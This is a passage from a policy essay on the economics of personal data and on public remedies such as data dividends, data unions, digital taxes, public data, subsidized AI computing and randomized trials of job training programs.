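Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse. A tax set separately for each person could solve it but would be impractical, and the same tax on every data sale would help only under some conditions. They propose instead that an intermediary transform each person's data before a platform sees it, removing whatever it reveals about other people.

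The problem grows with the number of people. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) shows that a platform has to compensate a person only for how her own disclosure affects her, not for what other people's data already reveals about her. Suppose a company wants to know the average price that people would pay for a bicycle, and each person's data is a noisy clue. If the company has data on a thousand people, leaving one out worsens the estimate by about a millionth of the original squared error. If it paid each person for what her own record adds, it would pay out in total about a thousandth of what the whole data set is worth.

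This may also explain why people say they value privacy and then sell it cheaply. In a survey cited by Jones and Tonetti, most of the MIT students who took part were willing to sell other people's data, the email addresses of three close friends, for a pizza.

One person's data can also help others, as when drivers' locations reveal a traffic jam to those behind them. Bergemann and colleagues find that sharing data hurts consumers when they already know what they want, because they learn little from other people's data while the seller learns how much it can charge them.

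Jones and Tonetti conclude that firms share too little data, while Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that people share too much. They disagree in large part because they have different kinds of data in mind. In Jones and Tonetti's model, one person's data never compromises anyone else's privacy. That seems reasonable for scans used to train software to find tumors, but not for data that lets a company infer a person's health or debts from those of her relatives and neighbors.

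### Two estimates of a data dividend

A *data dividend* is an equal payment to everyone out of the income from data. One way to estimate it is to divide a platform's profit among its users. *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Meta had an operating profit of about $22.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, excluding a one-time charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that an average of 3.64 billion people used its apps each day. That is about $6.30 per daily user for the quarter, or $25 a year before tax. This estimate is generous because it treats the whole profit as a return on users' data, with nothing for the software, the brand or the company's investors.

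The other way to estimate the value of data per person is to start from the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti guess that data accounts for no more than 5 percent of GDP. U.S. output is roughly $90,000 a person, so 5 percent would be about $4,500 a year, or $18,000 for a family of four.

The second estimate is 180 times the first. Part of the difference arises because Meta's profit per user is a world average, and American users are worth much more to advertisers. In late 2023, Facebook's revenue per user in the United States and Canada was about five times the world average. If the same ratio holds for profit, the dividend for an American would be about $130.

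That still leaves a roughly 35-fold gap, mostly because the estimates count different things. Meta is one company, while the 5 percent covers data from the whole country, including hospital scans, shop receipts and factory sensor readings, much of which has little to do with anyone's private life. The 5 percent is also a guess at data's total contribution, before subtracting the cost of collecting it. Customers already receive part of this value through lower prices and free apps.

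A dividend of $4,500 a person would take about two-fifths of corporate profits, which were 11.7 percent of U.S. income in 2025. Firms would probably raise prices to cover some of it, as they do in Jones and Tonetti's model.

The twins' example suggests that a person might get close to nothing by selling her own data, and neither estimate measures that price. Selling individually would also favor the rich, because advertisers pay more to reach people who spend more. An equal dividend would favor the poor, but it would narrow the income gap only slightly in percentage terms. A payment of $130 is 0.65 percent of a $20,000 income and 0.065 percent of a $200,000 one.

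### Unions and payments

Companies have long paid some people directly for their data. Nielsen, which measures audiences for advertisers, gives people rewards for access to their browsing and purchases. In the late 2010s, Facebook paid volunteers up to $20 a month to let it see almost everything they did on their phones. Twenty dollars is nearly ten times Meta's current monthly profit per user. The payments were probably worthwhile because Facebook could learn from a small panel how millions of similar people behave, without paying them.

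Data unions have had less success, and none appears to have won regular payments from a large platform. Andrew Yang, a former U.S. presidential candidate, started the Data Dividend Project in 2020 to bargain on behalf of people with rights under California's privacy law. The case for data unions remains largely theoretical. *Competitive Markets for Personal Data* (Galperti, Liu and Perego, 2024) finds that a competitive market can fail even when consumers own their data, because platforms control which offers reach them. A union that manages its members' data is one of the paper's three proposed remedies.

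An ordinary labor union has done better. American actors went on strike for almost four months in 2023 and won a contract that requires film studios to get performers' consent and pay them before using digital replicas of them. The actors could stop production by refusing to work, whereas users who leave a social network lose touch with their friends.

Payments for AI training material have gone mainly to those who own copyrights or websites. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by book authors, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. Publishers were due a share of the payment for many of the books. The judge had ruled that training AI on books was lawful but that downloading pirated copies to build a library was not, so the settlement covered piracy. Authors whose books the company had bought and scanned had no claim.

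Reddit's licensing income likewise goes to the company and its shareholders, although its users wrote the posts. People whose clicks and searches improve a product are in an even weaker position, because they have no copyright in that data.

Illinois is an exception because a 2008 state law lets people sue companies that collect scans of their faces without consent. Facebook settled one such case for $650 million, and about 1.6 million people received roughly $400 each. In 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement with Clearview AI, which had copied billions of photos from the internet to build a face recognition service. The company could not afford a large cash payment, so the people in the lawsuit received a claim to 23 percent of its value.

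### Taxes and public funds

A tax avoids the need to bargain with each person. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for a data dividend in 2019 but did not say how it would work. A bill introduced in New York in 2021 would have taxed companies on the number of New Yorkers whose data they collect, at up to 50 cents a person each month. At that rate, a company would owe $6 a year per person whether it earned $25 or $3 from each, so the tax would fall hardest on companies that make little from each person's data.

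Other governments have taxed revenue instead. Maryland passed a tax on digital advertising in 2021. Britain introduced a 2 percent tax on the revenue of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces in 2020, and Google then added a 2 percent fee to advertisements shown in Britain. Small businesses that advertise on Google therefore pay part of a tax meant to fall on its shareholders.

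A public fund that owns shares does not have to work out what anyone's data is worth. Norway has invested its oil revenue in companies around the world, including Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, and spends part of the returns on public services. Alaska's oil fund pays every eligible resident the same dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. State funds from Singapore and Qatar invested in Anthropic in 2025, though neither pays citizens a dividend from the investment.

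Such a fund would collect profits from chips and data centers as well as from data, so it would still work if data turned out to matter little. But a government has to get the shares first, and few have oil money to buy them. If the United States owned a tenth of Meta, its share of the operating profit would be about $9 billion a year, or $27 per American. To pay each American $1,000 a year, as Alaska did for its residents, the fund would need about $340 billion of profit a year, nearly four times Meta's entire operating profit.

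## Public data, subsidized computing and training

A government can provide useful data, computing power and the skills to use them, which data-rich firms already have, without having to work out what people's data is worth. Taxpayers bear the cost, and the effect on the class divide depends on who takes up the offer.

### Data the public has already paid for

Official statistics are the clearest case of nonrival data that everyone can share. The U.S. Census Bureau asks households about their income and rent and publishes averages for each neighborhood. A statistics agency has no competitors, so it lacks the motive to hoard data that Jones and Tonetti describe. Its main reason to withhold data is privacy, and publishing averages instead of individual answers removes most of that risk.

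A bakery chain can use these averages to decide where to open a shop. Free data should help a chain with ten shops more than one with a thousand, because only the larger chain could pay for its own survey. But the larger chain also has analysts who can get more out of the same tables.

Public satellite images helped small gold-mining firms more than large ones. The economist Abhishek Nagaraj studied Landsat, a U.S. government program that has photographed the Earth from space since 1972. Because of clouds and technical faults, some regions got usable images years before others. Once the satellites had mapped a region, the rate of significant gold discoveries there nearly doubled, and newcomers' share of the market rose from about 10 to 25 percent.

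Estimates in money are rarer. Britain's National Underground Asset Register combines data from more than 600 owners of pipes and cables, so that crews can dig up roads without hitting a water main. DSIT's *National Data Library* (2026), a progress update from the government department in charge of the library, says that the register creates over £400 million of economic growth a year, or about £6 per person in Britain. The government is valuing its own project, and the register gives secure access to its data rather than publishing it openly. Utilities and building firms gain first, and households gain only if bills or roadworks shrink.

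### Britain, Europe and the United States

Britain is turning its open data website, data.gov.uk, into a National Data Library, with more than £100 million of funding. According to *The National Data Library roadmap* (2026), the old directory had gone without regular maintenance for several years. Between February and August 2026 the team removed over 60,000 broken links and arranged widely used data into more than 70 collections on subjects such as transport and land.

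The National Data Library does not host data and cannot make any department publish it. So far it has improved the cataloging of public data without adding to the supply. Its managers may also have trouble getting more data from other departments. Global Government Forum's *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project* cites interviews with 12 of the country's most senior civil servants, several of whom said that departments hold back data because of perceived risk and a lack of clear incentives, and rarely because of the law.

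DSIT is also running five trial projects. One would use weather data to help a café decide whether to stock hot chocolate or ice cream. Another would combine records of earnings, benefits and energy use to find households that need help with their bills. The household project could help poor families more than any open data set, because they would not have to analyze the data themselves.

The European Union supports "data spaces", which are shared rules and software that let organizations in one field exchange data while each keeps control of its own. The Commission has planned them for more than a dozen fields, including farming, energy and manufacturing. The health data space is the furthest along in law, but researchers and companies cannot apply for most of its data until March 2029. Open data has moved faster, and since June 2024 EU governments have had to publish certain valuable data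 sets free of charge, including weather records and basic information on companies.

In the United States, cuts to public data have mattered more than any new program. In 2025 the Education Department reduced the staff of its statistics center from about 100 to three. The center had run four surveys that followed students from school into work, which the National Academies' *Economic and Social Mobility* (2025) calls valuable evidence on early-life mobility. The Agriculture Department ended its yearly report on household hunger. The Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped collecting prices in three cities, and because of a government shutdown it never measured unemployment for October 2025.

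The bureau costs about $700 million a year, or roughly $2 per American. A large retailer can partly replace lost statistics with its own sales records or paid research that a small one cannot afford. Researchers also lose the means to check whether the class divide is widening. Even before the cuts, scholars outside the Census Bureau could use its tax records only for years before 1995.

### Time on public computers

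The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is the American program for sharing computing power. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, started it as a trial in January 2024 with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. Government Executive (2026) reports that the trial was due to expire in January 2026 but the program is now becoming permanent.

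Researchers apply with a project, and the operators allocate processor time in tiers. The trial supported more than 500 projects and 5,000 students, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub*. That is about one project for every eight American colleges. In Government Technology, Preston Smith, who runs Purdue University's advanced computing center, divides the users into people with long experience of large computers and scientists who are just learning to apply AI. A shortage of processors holds back both groups.

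Much of what federal agencies contributed to the program already existed. An NSF list of contributions includes the farm census and time on Summit, which was the world's fastest supercomputer in 2018 and was retired in 2024. NSF has now awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run the program (Bruch, 2026). The money pays for coordination, a website, support and training, while partners supply most of the machines. The hardware alone for xAI's largest system cost 200 times as much as the award.

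Europe and India give companies more access to subsidized computing. By late 2025 the EU had chosen 19 sites for its "AI factories", which are public supercomputers with support staff. Small firms and start-ups can use them free in three tiers: up to 5,000 chip-hours for beginners, up to 50,000 for experienced users, and more for large projects. In India, private data centers offer their chips at agreed prices, and the government pays up to 40 percent for start-ups, universities and public bodies. The average price after the subsidy was about 75 cents per chip-hour in 2025.

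| | Main users | Size |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR trial (U.S.) | Universities and nonprofits | More than 500 projects |
| JUPITER (Germany), one of the EU's largest machines | Scientists, some start-ups | About 24,000 chips |
| India's subsidized pool | Start-ups and universities | About 38,000 chips in 2025 |
| xAI's largest system | xAI | 200,000 chips in early 2025 |

A company with 200,000 chips uses 50,000 chip-hours in fifteen minutes. India's largest early grant, to the start-up Sarvam AI, was for 4,096 chips. That is enough to train a respectable model but only 2 percent of the number xAI had at one site. The leading companies have greatly expanded their computing capacity since then.

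Subsidized computing can still matter to someone with modest needs. At a commercial price of, say, $2.50 per chip-hour, 50,000 hours would cost a start-up $125,000, which could pay an engineer for a year. For a small bakery chain that needs 5,000 ordinary processor-hours, free computing time would save only $1,000, and filling in the application might cost nearly as much. The subsidies therefore mainly help people who build or study AI models, while most small firms only use them.

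American start-ups and small businesses can apply to NAIRR only if they already have a federal grant, so universities dominate the program. India's program gives the clearest advantage to new firms, though part of the subsidy goes to the data centers that own the chips. No published study seems to compare applicants who received public computing time with similar ones who did not. The programs report their numbers of projects and chips, which indicate demand but not whether recipients achieved anything they could not have done otherwise.

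### Job training by lottery

The evidence on training is far better. *Sectoral* programs prepare low-income adults, mostly without a college degree, for jobs in an industry where local employers are hiring. Researchers have tested several of these programs by assigning places to qualified applicants by lottery. Applicants who don't get a place form the control group and are free to look for training elsewhere. Since only luck separates the two groups, a later gap in average earnings shows the effect of the program. The averages include people who won a place and dropped out.

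*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) combines four such evaluations with 6,465 participants. One of them, WorkAdvance, tested the same model at four organizations between 2011 and 2013. Per Scholas, in New York, taught IT support, and the others trained people for work such as trucking, manufacturing, health care and pest control.

| Program | Cost per person | Earnings gain in year 2 | Latest gain |
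|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance, all four sites | $4,500–$7,500 | 14% | 12% in year 6 |
| Per Scholas, in WorkAdvance | $8,000 | 26% | 5% in year 10 |
| Project QUEST | $14,400 | None, still in training | 15–20% in years 9–14 |
| Year Up | $35,000 | 39% | 30% in year 7 |

The costs are in dollars of different years, from 2018 to 2025, and the WorkAdvance figures are net of the cost of the control group's services. By comparison, three other U.S. programs for young people raised earnings by less than 10 percent after three or four years.

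Most of WorkAdvance's lasting gain came from Per Scholas. CLEAR (2026), the U.S. Labor Department's review of employment research, reports that none of the other three sites had a statistically detectable effect on earnings after seven years. At Per Scholas, people offered a place earned over $5,000 more than the control group in years 7 and 8, but only about $2,000 more in year 10, a difference small enough to be chance. *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025), from Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the long follow-up, puts the total gain over ten years at about $42,000, or 16 percent. Both trials of Per Scholas took place in the Bronx, and a trial in other cities is under way.

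Project QUEST, in San Antonio, pays for low-income adults to study full-time at community colleges, mostly for health care jobs such as nursing, and gives them weekly counseling. Participants earn less while studying, so their earnings gains appeared only after about three years. According to Arnold Ventures' *Project QUEST* (2024), the gains were still about $6,000 a year in years 9 to 14, though those in the last two years were not statistically significant. The study included only 410 people, so the estimates are rough.

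The Education Department's What Works Clearinghouse, which rates research, did not credit Project QUEST with any effect on earnings. Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* objects that the clearinghouse looked only at years 3, 5 and 7, rejected results that narrowly missed its threshold, and left out a newer follow-up. The objection is mostly right, since year 7 is no more informative than year 9. But the disagreement also shows how much the findings depend on data from a few hundred people.

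Year Up has the strongest results. It takes people aged 18 to 24 who are neither studying nor working full-time, trains them for six months in IT or finance, and then places them in six-month internships. In its trial of 2,544 people in eight metropolitan areas, those who won a place earned $35,589 in the seventh year, while the control group earned $27,338. Participants' families had an average income of about $27,000 before the program (Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Year Up's Original Model* (2026)). By their late twenties, the control group earned about as much as their whole families had before the program, and the Year Up group earned about 30% more than that. This comparison uses averages from different stages of life, but it is the closest any of these trials comes to measuring absolute mobility.

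ACF's *Benefits that Last* (2022), the official evaluation of Year Up, estimates that society gained $2.46 for every dollar spent, even if the effect ended after seven years. Employers paid 59 percent of the cost through fees for the interns. A separate trial of a cheaper version of Year Up found no effect on earnings after three years.

### Why the training works

Better jobs explain more of the gain than extra months of work do. In WorkAdvance, people who won a place worked in 5 percent more quarters in years 2 and 3 but earned 13 percent more. For the extra quarters to explain the whole gain, each would have had to pay well over twice the usual amount. At Per Scholas, the training moved people into occupations with average pay about 45 percent higher.

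Katz and colleagues compare three explanations for the programs' gains. One is that employers provide too little training because rivals can hire away the people they train. Suppose training a technician costs $6,000 and makes her worth $4,000 a year more than she is paid, for five years. An employer that expects her to leave after one year would lose $2,000, so it does not train her, even though the training is worth $20,000 to employers as a group. A second explanation is that the programs spot new demand for a skill before other schools do, so the gains should fade as others catch up. The third is that most of the gains come from coaching and help with finding jobs, and the technical course adds little.

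The lasting gains at QUEST and Year Up favor the first explanation. WorkAdvance provides a weak test of the third. Two of its sites initially tried to place about half their participants in jobs before training them, then largely abandoned this because the results were poor. Gains were larger for people who enrolled later, but the difference could be due to chance.

The choice of industry also matters. Common jobs for graduates included network administrator, which paid about $63,000 on average, and personal care aide, which paid about $13,000. Three newer health care programs with six to eight months of training produced no detectable gains over three years. They seem to have trained people for lower-paid jobs than QUEST did, and their participants received little more training than the control groups found on their own.

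All the successful programs screen applicants. Per Scholas required a high school diploma or its equivalent, and its first trial also required tenth-grade reading and mathematics. It looked for people who could finish the course but would have trouble finding a good job without it. The control group passed the same screening, so screening does not inflate the measured gain. It may help the programs work, however, because employers who would otherwise ignore these applicants may trust an organization that vouches for them. The trials do not show how people who read at a fifth-grade level would fare, because the programs do not admit them.

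Lotteries also don't measure effects on people outside the trial. If a Per Scholas graduate gets a help desk job that another Bronx applicant would have had, the trial measures the graduate's gain but not the other applicant's loss. Katz and colleagues cite a French experiment that found such losses where jobs were scarce but not where employers were struggling to hire. They expect small losses because these programs choose growing industries, but those industries may not keep growing.

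### Short certificates in data analysis

Online certificates are far cheaper. Google's data analytics certificate, on the course website Coursera, requires no experience or degree and costs about $300 over six months. Coursera's *Google Data Analytics Certificate* advertises that 75 percent of U.S. graduates of Google's certificates report career progress, such as a new job or a raise, within six months. That figure comes from a 2022 survey of graduates, so it leaves out everyone who quit. Merit America, which sells a version with coaching and so has an interest in reporting a low figure, says that 14 percent of U.S. learners finish a professional certificate on Coursera on their own. If both figures are right, about one starter in ten finishes and then reports progress (0.14 × 0.75).

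Some trainees would have moved up without the training. In the first Per Scholas trial, participants had earned an average of $10,833 in the year before they applied. In the second year of the trial, people offered training earned an average of $19,343, while the control group earned $14,680. The program therefore caused only a little over half of the $8,510 gain. A survey of graduates alone could not have separated the program's effect from the increase that would have happened anyway.

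No randomized trial appears to have tested whether earning a data analysis certificate raises pay. *The Value of Non-Traditional Credentials in the Labor Market* (2024) reports an experiment on displaying certificates. Coursera encouraged a random half of learners who had earned certificates to add them to their profiles on LinkedIn, a professional networking site, and let them do so in two clicks. The encouraged learners were about 6 percent more likely than the others to report a new job within a year, and the effect was larger among people who had seemed harder to employ. Because everyone in the experiment had a certificate, the result measures only the benefit of showing one, which is modest but takes little effort to obtain.

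### Training for jobs that AI can do

The trials ended too early to show whether the gains survive AI. Year Up's seventh year fell around 2020 and 2021, and nearly all of Per Scholas's tenth year came before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. AI therefore cannot explain why Per Scholas's lead shrank.

These programs train people for jobs such as help desk work, software testing and basic financial operations, where AI tools are strongest. The drop in young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI is a bad sign for new graduates. The employers who hire Year Up's graduates also pay most of its costs through internships, so if they want fewer beginners, the program will have less money as well as fewer jobs to offer.

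Programs that work closely with employers can change what they teach. Per Scholas moved from computer repair in the early 2000s to broader IT skills in the 2010s, and it raised participants' earnings in both periods. Nursing, where QUEST has sent many of its students, requires physical work that chatbots cannot do. A fixed online course in data analysis looks more vulnerable, because ChatGPT already helps non-specialists clean data. Spotting a false result, such as the forecast built on invented data, is still a valuable skill, but people learn less of it from a beginner's certificate than from a job.

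### Firms, researchers and low-income workers

Public data mainly helps firms and researchers, and the gold discoveries suggest that small firms can gain the most. Subsidized computing goes to researchers and to founders of AI companies, who tend to be highly educated. Only the training programs select people for their low incomes, and only they have been tested in trials that measure income.

The $35 million for NAIRR's operations center would pay for about 4,400 places at Per Scholas. If each graduate gained $42,000 over ten years, as in the Bronx, they would earn about $184 million more in total. The comparison is unfair because it leaves out the benefits of research, and a single discovery could help millions of people, including those graduates. But nobody has estimated what the 500 projects are worth or how much of that value reaches poorer families.

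Larger training programs may not do as well as the small ones in the trials. San Antonio's voters approved a sales tax to expand Project QUEST's approach to the whole city, and the tax had raised $160 million by October 2024. The city's program, Ready to Work, aimed to place 80 percent of its graduates in full-time jobs paying at least $15 an hour within six months. It placed 59 percent in that time and 77 percent within a year, according to the San Antonio Report. Project QUEST, one of the four contractors, had a six-month rate of 60 percent despite its three decades of experience. There is no control group to compare these rates with, so the program's benefit could be large or zero.
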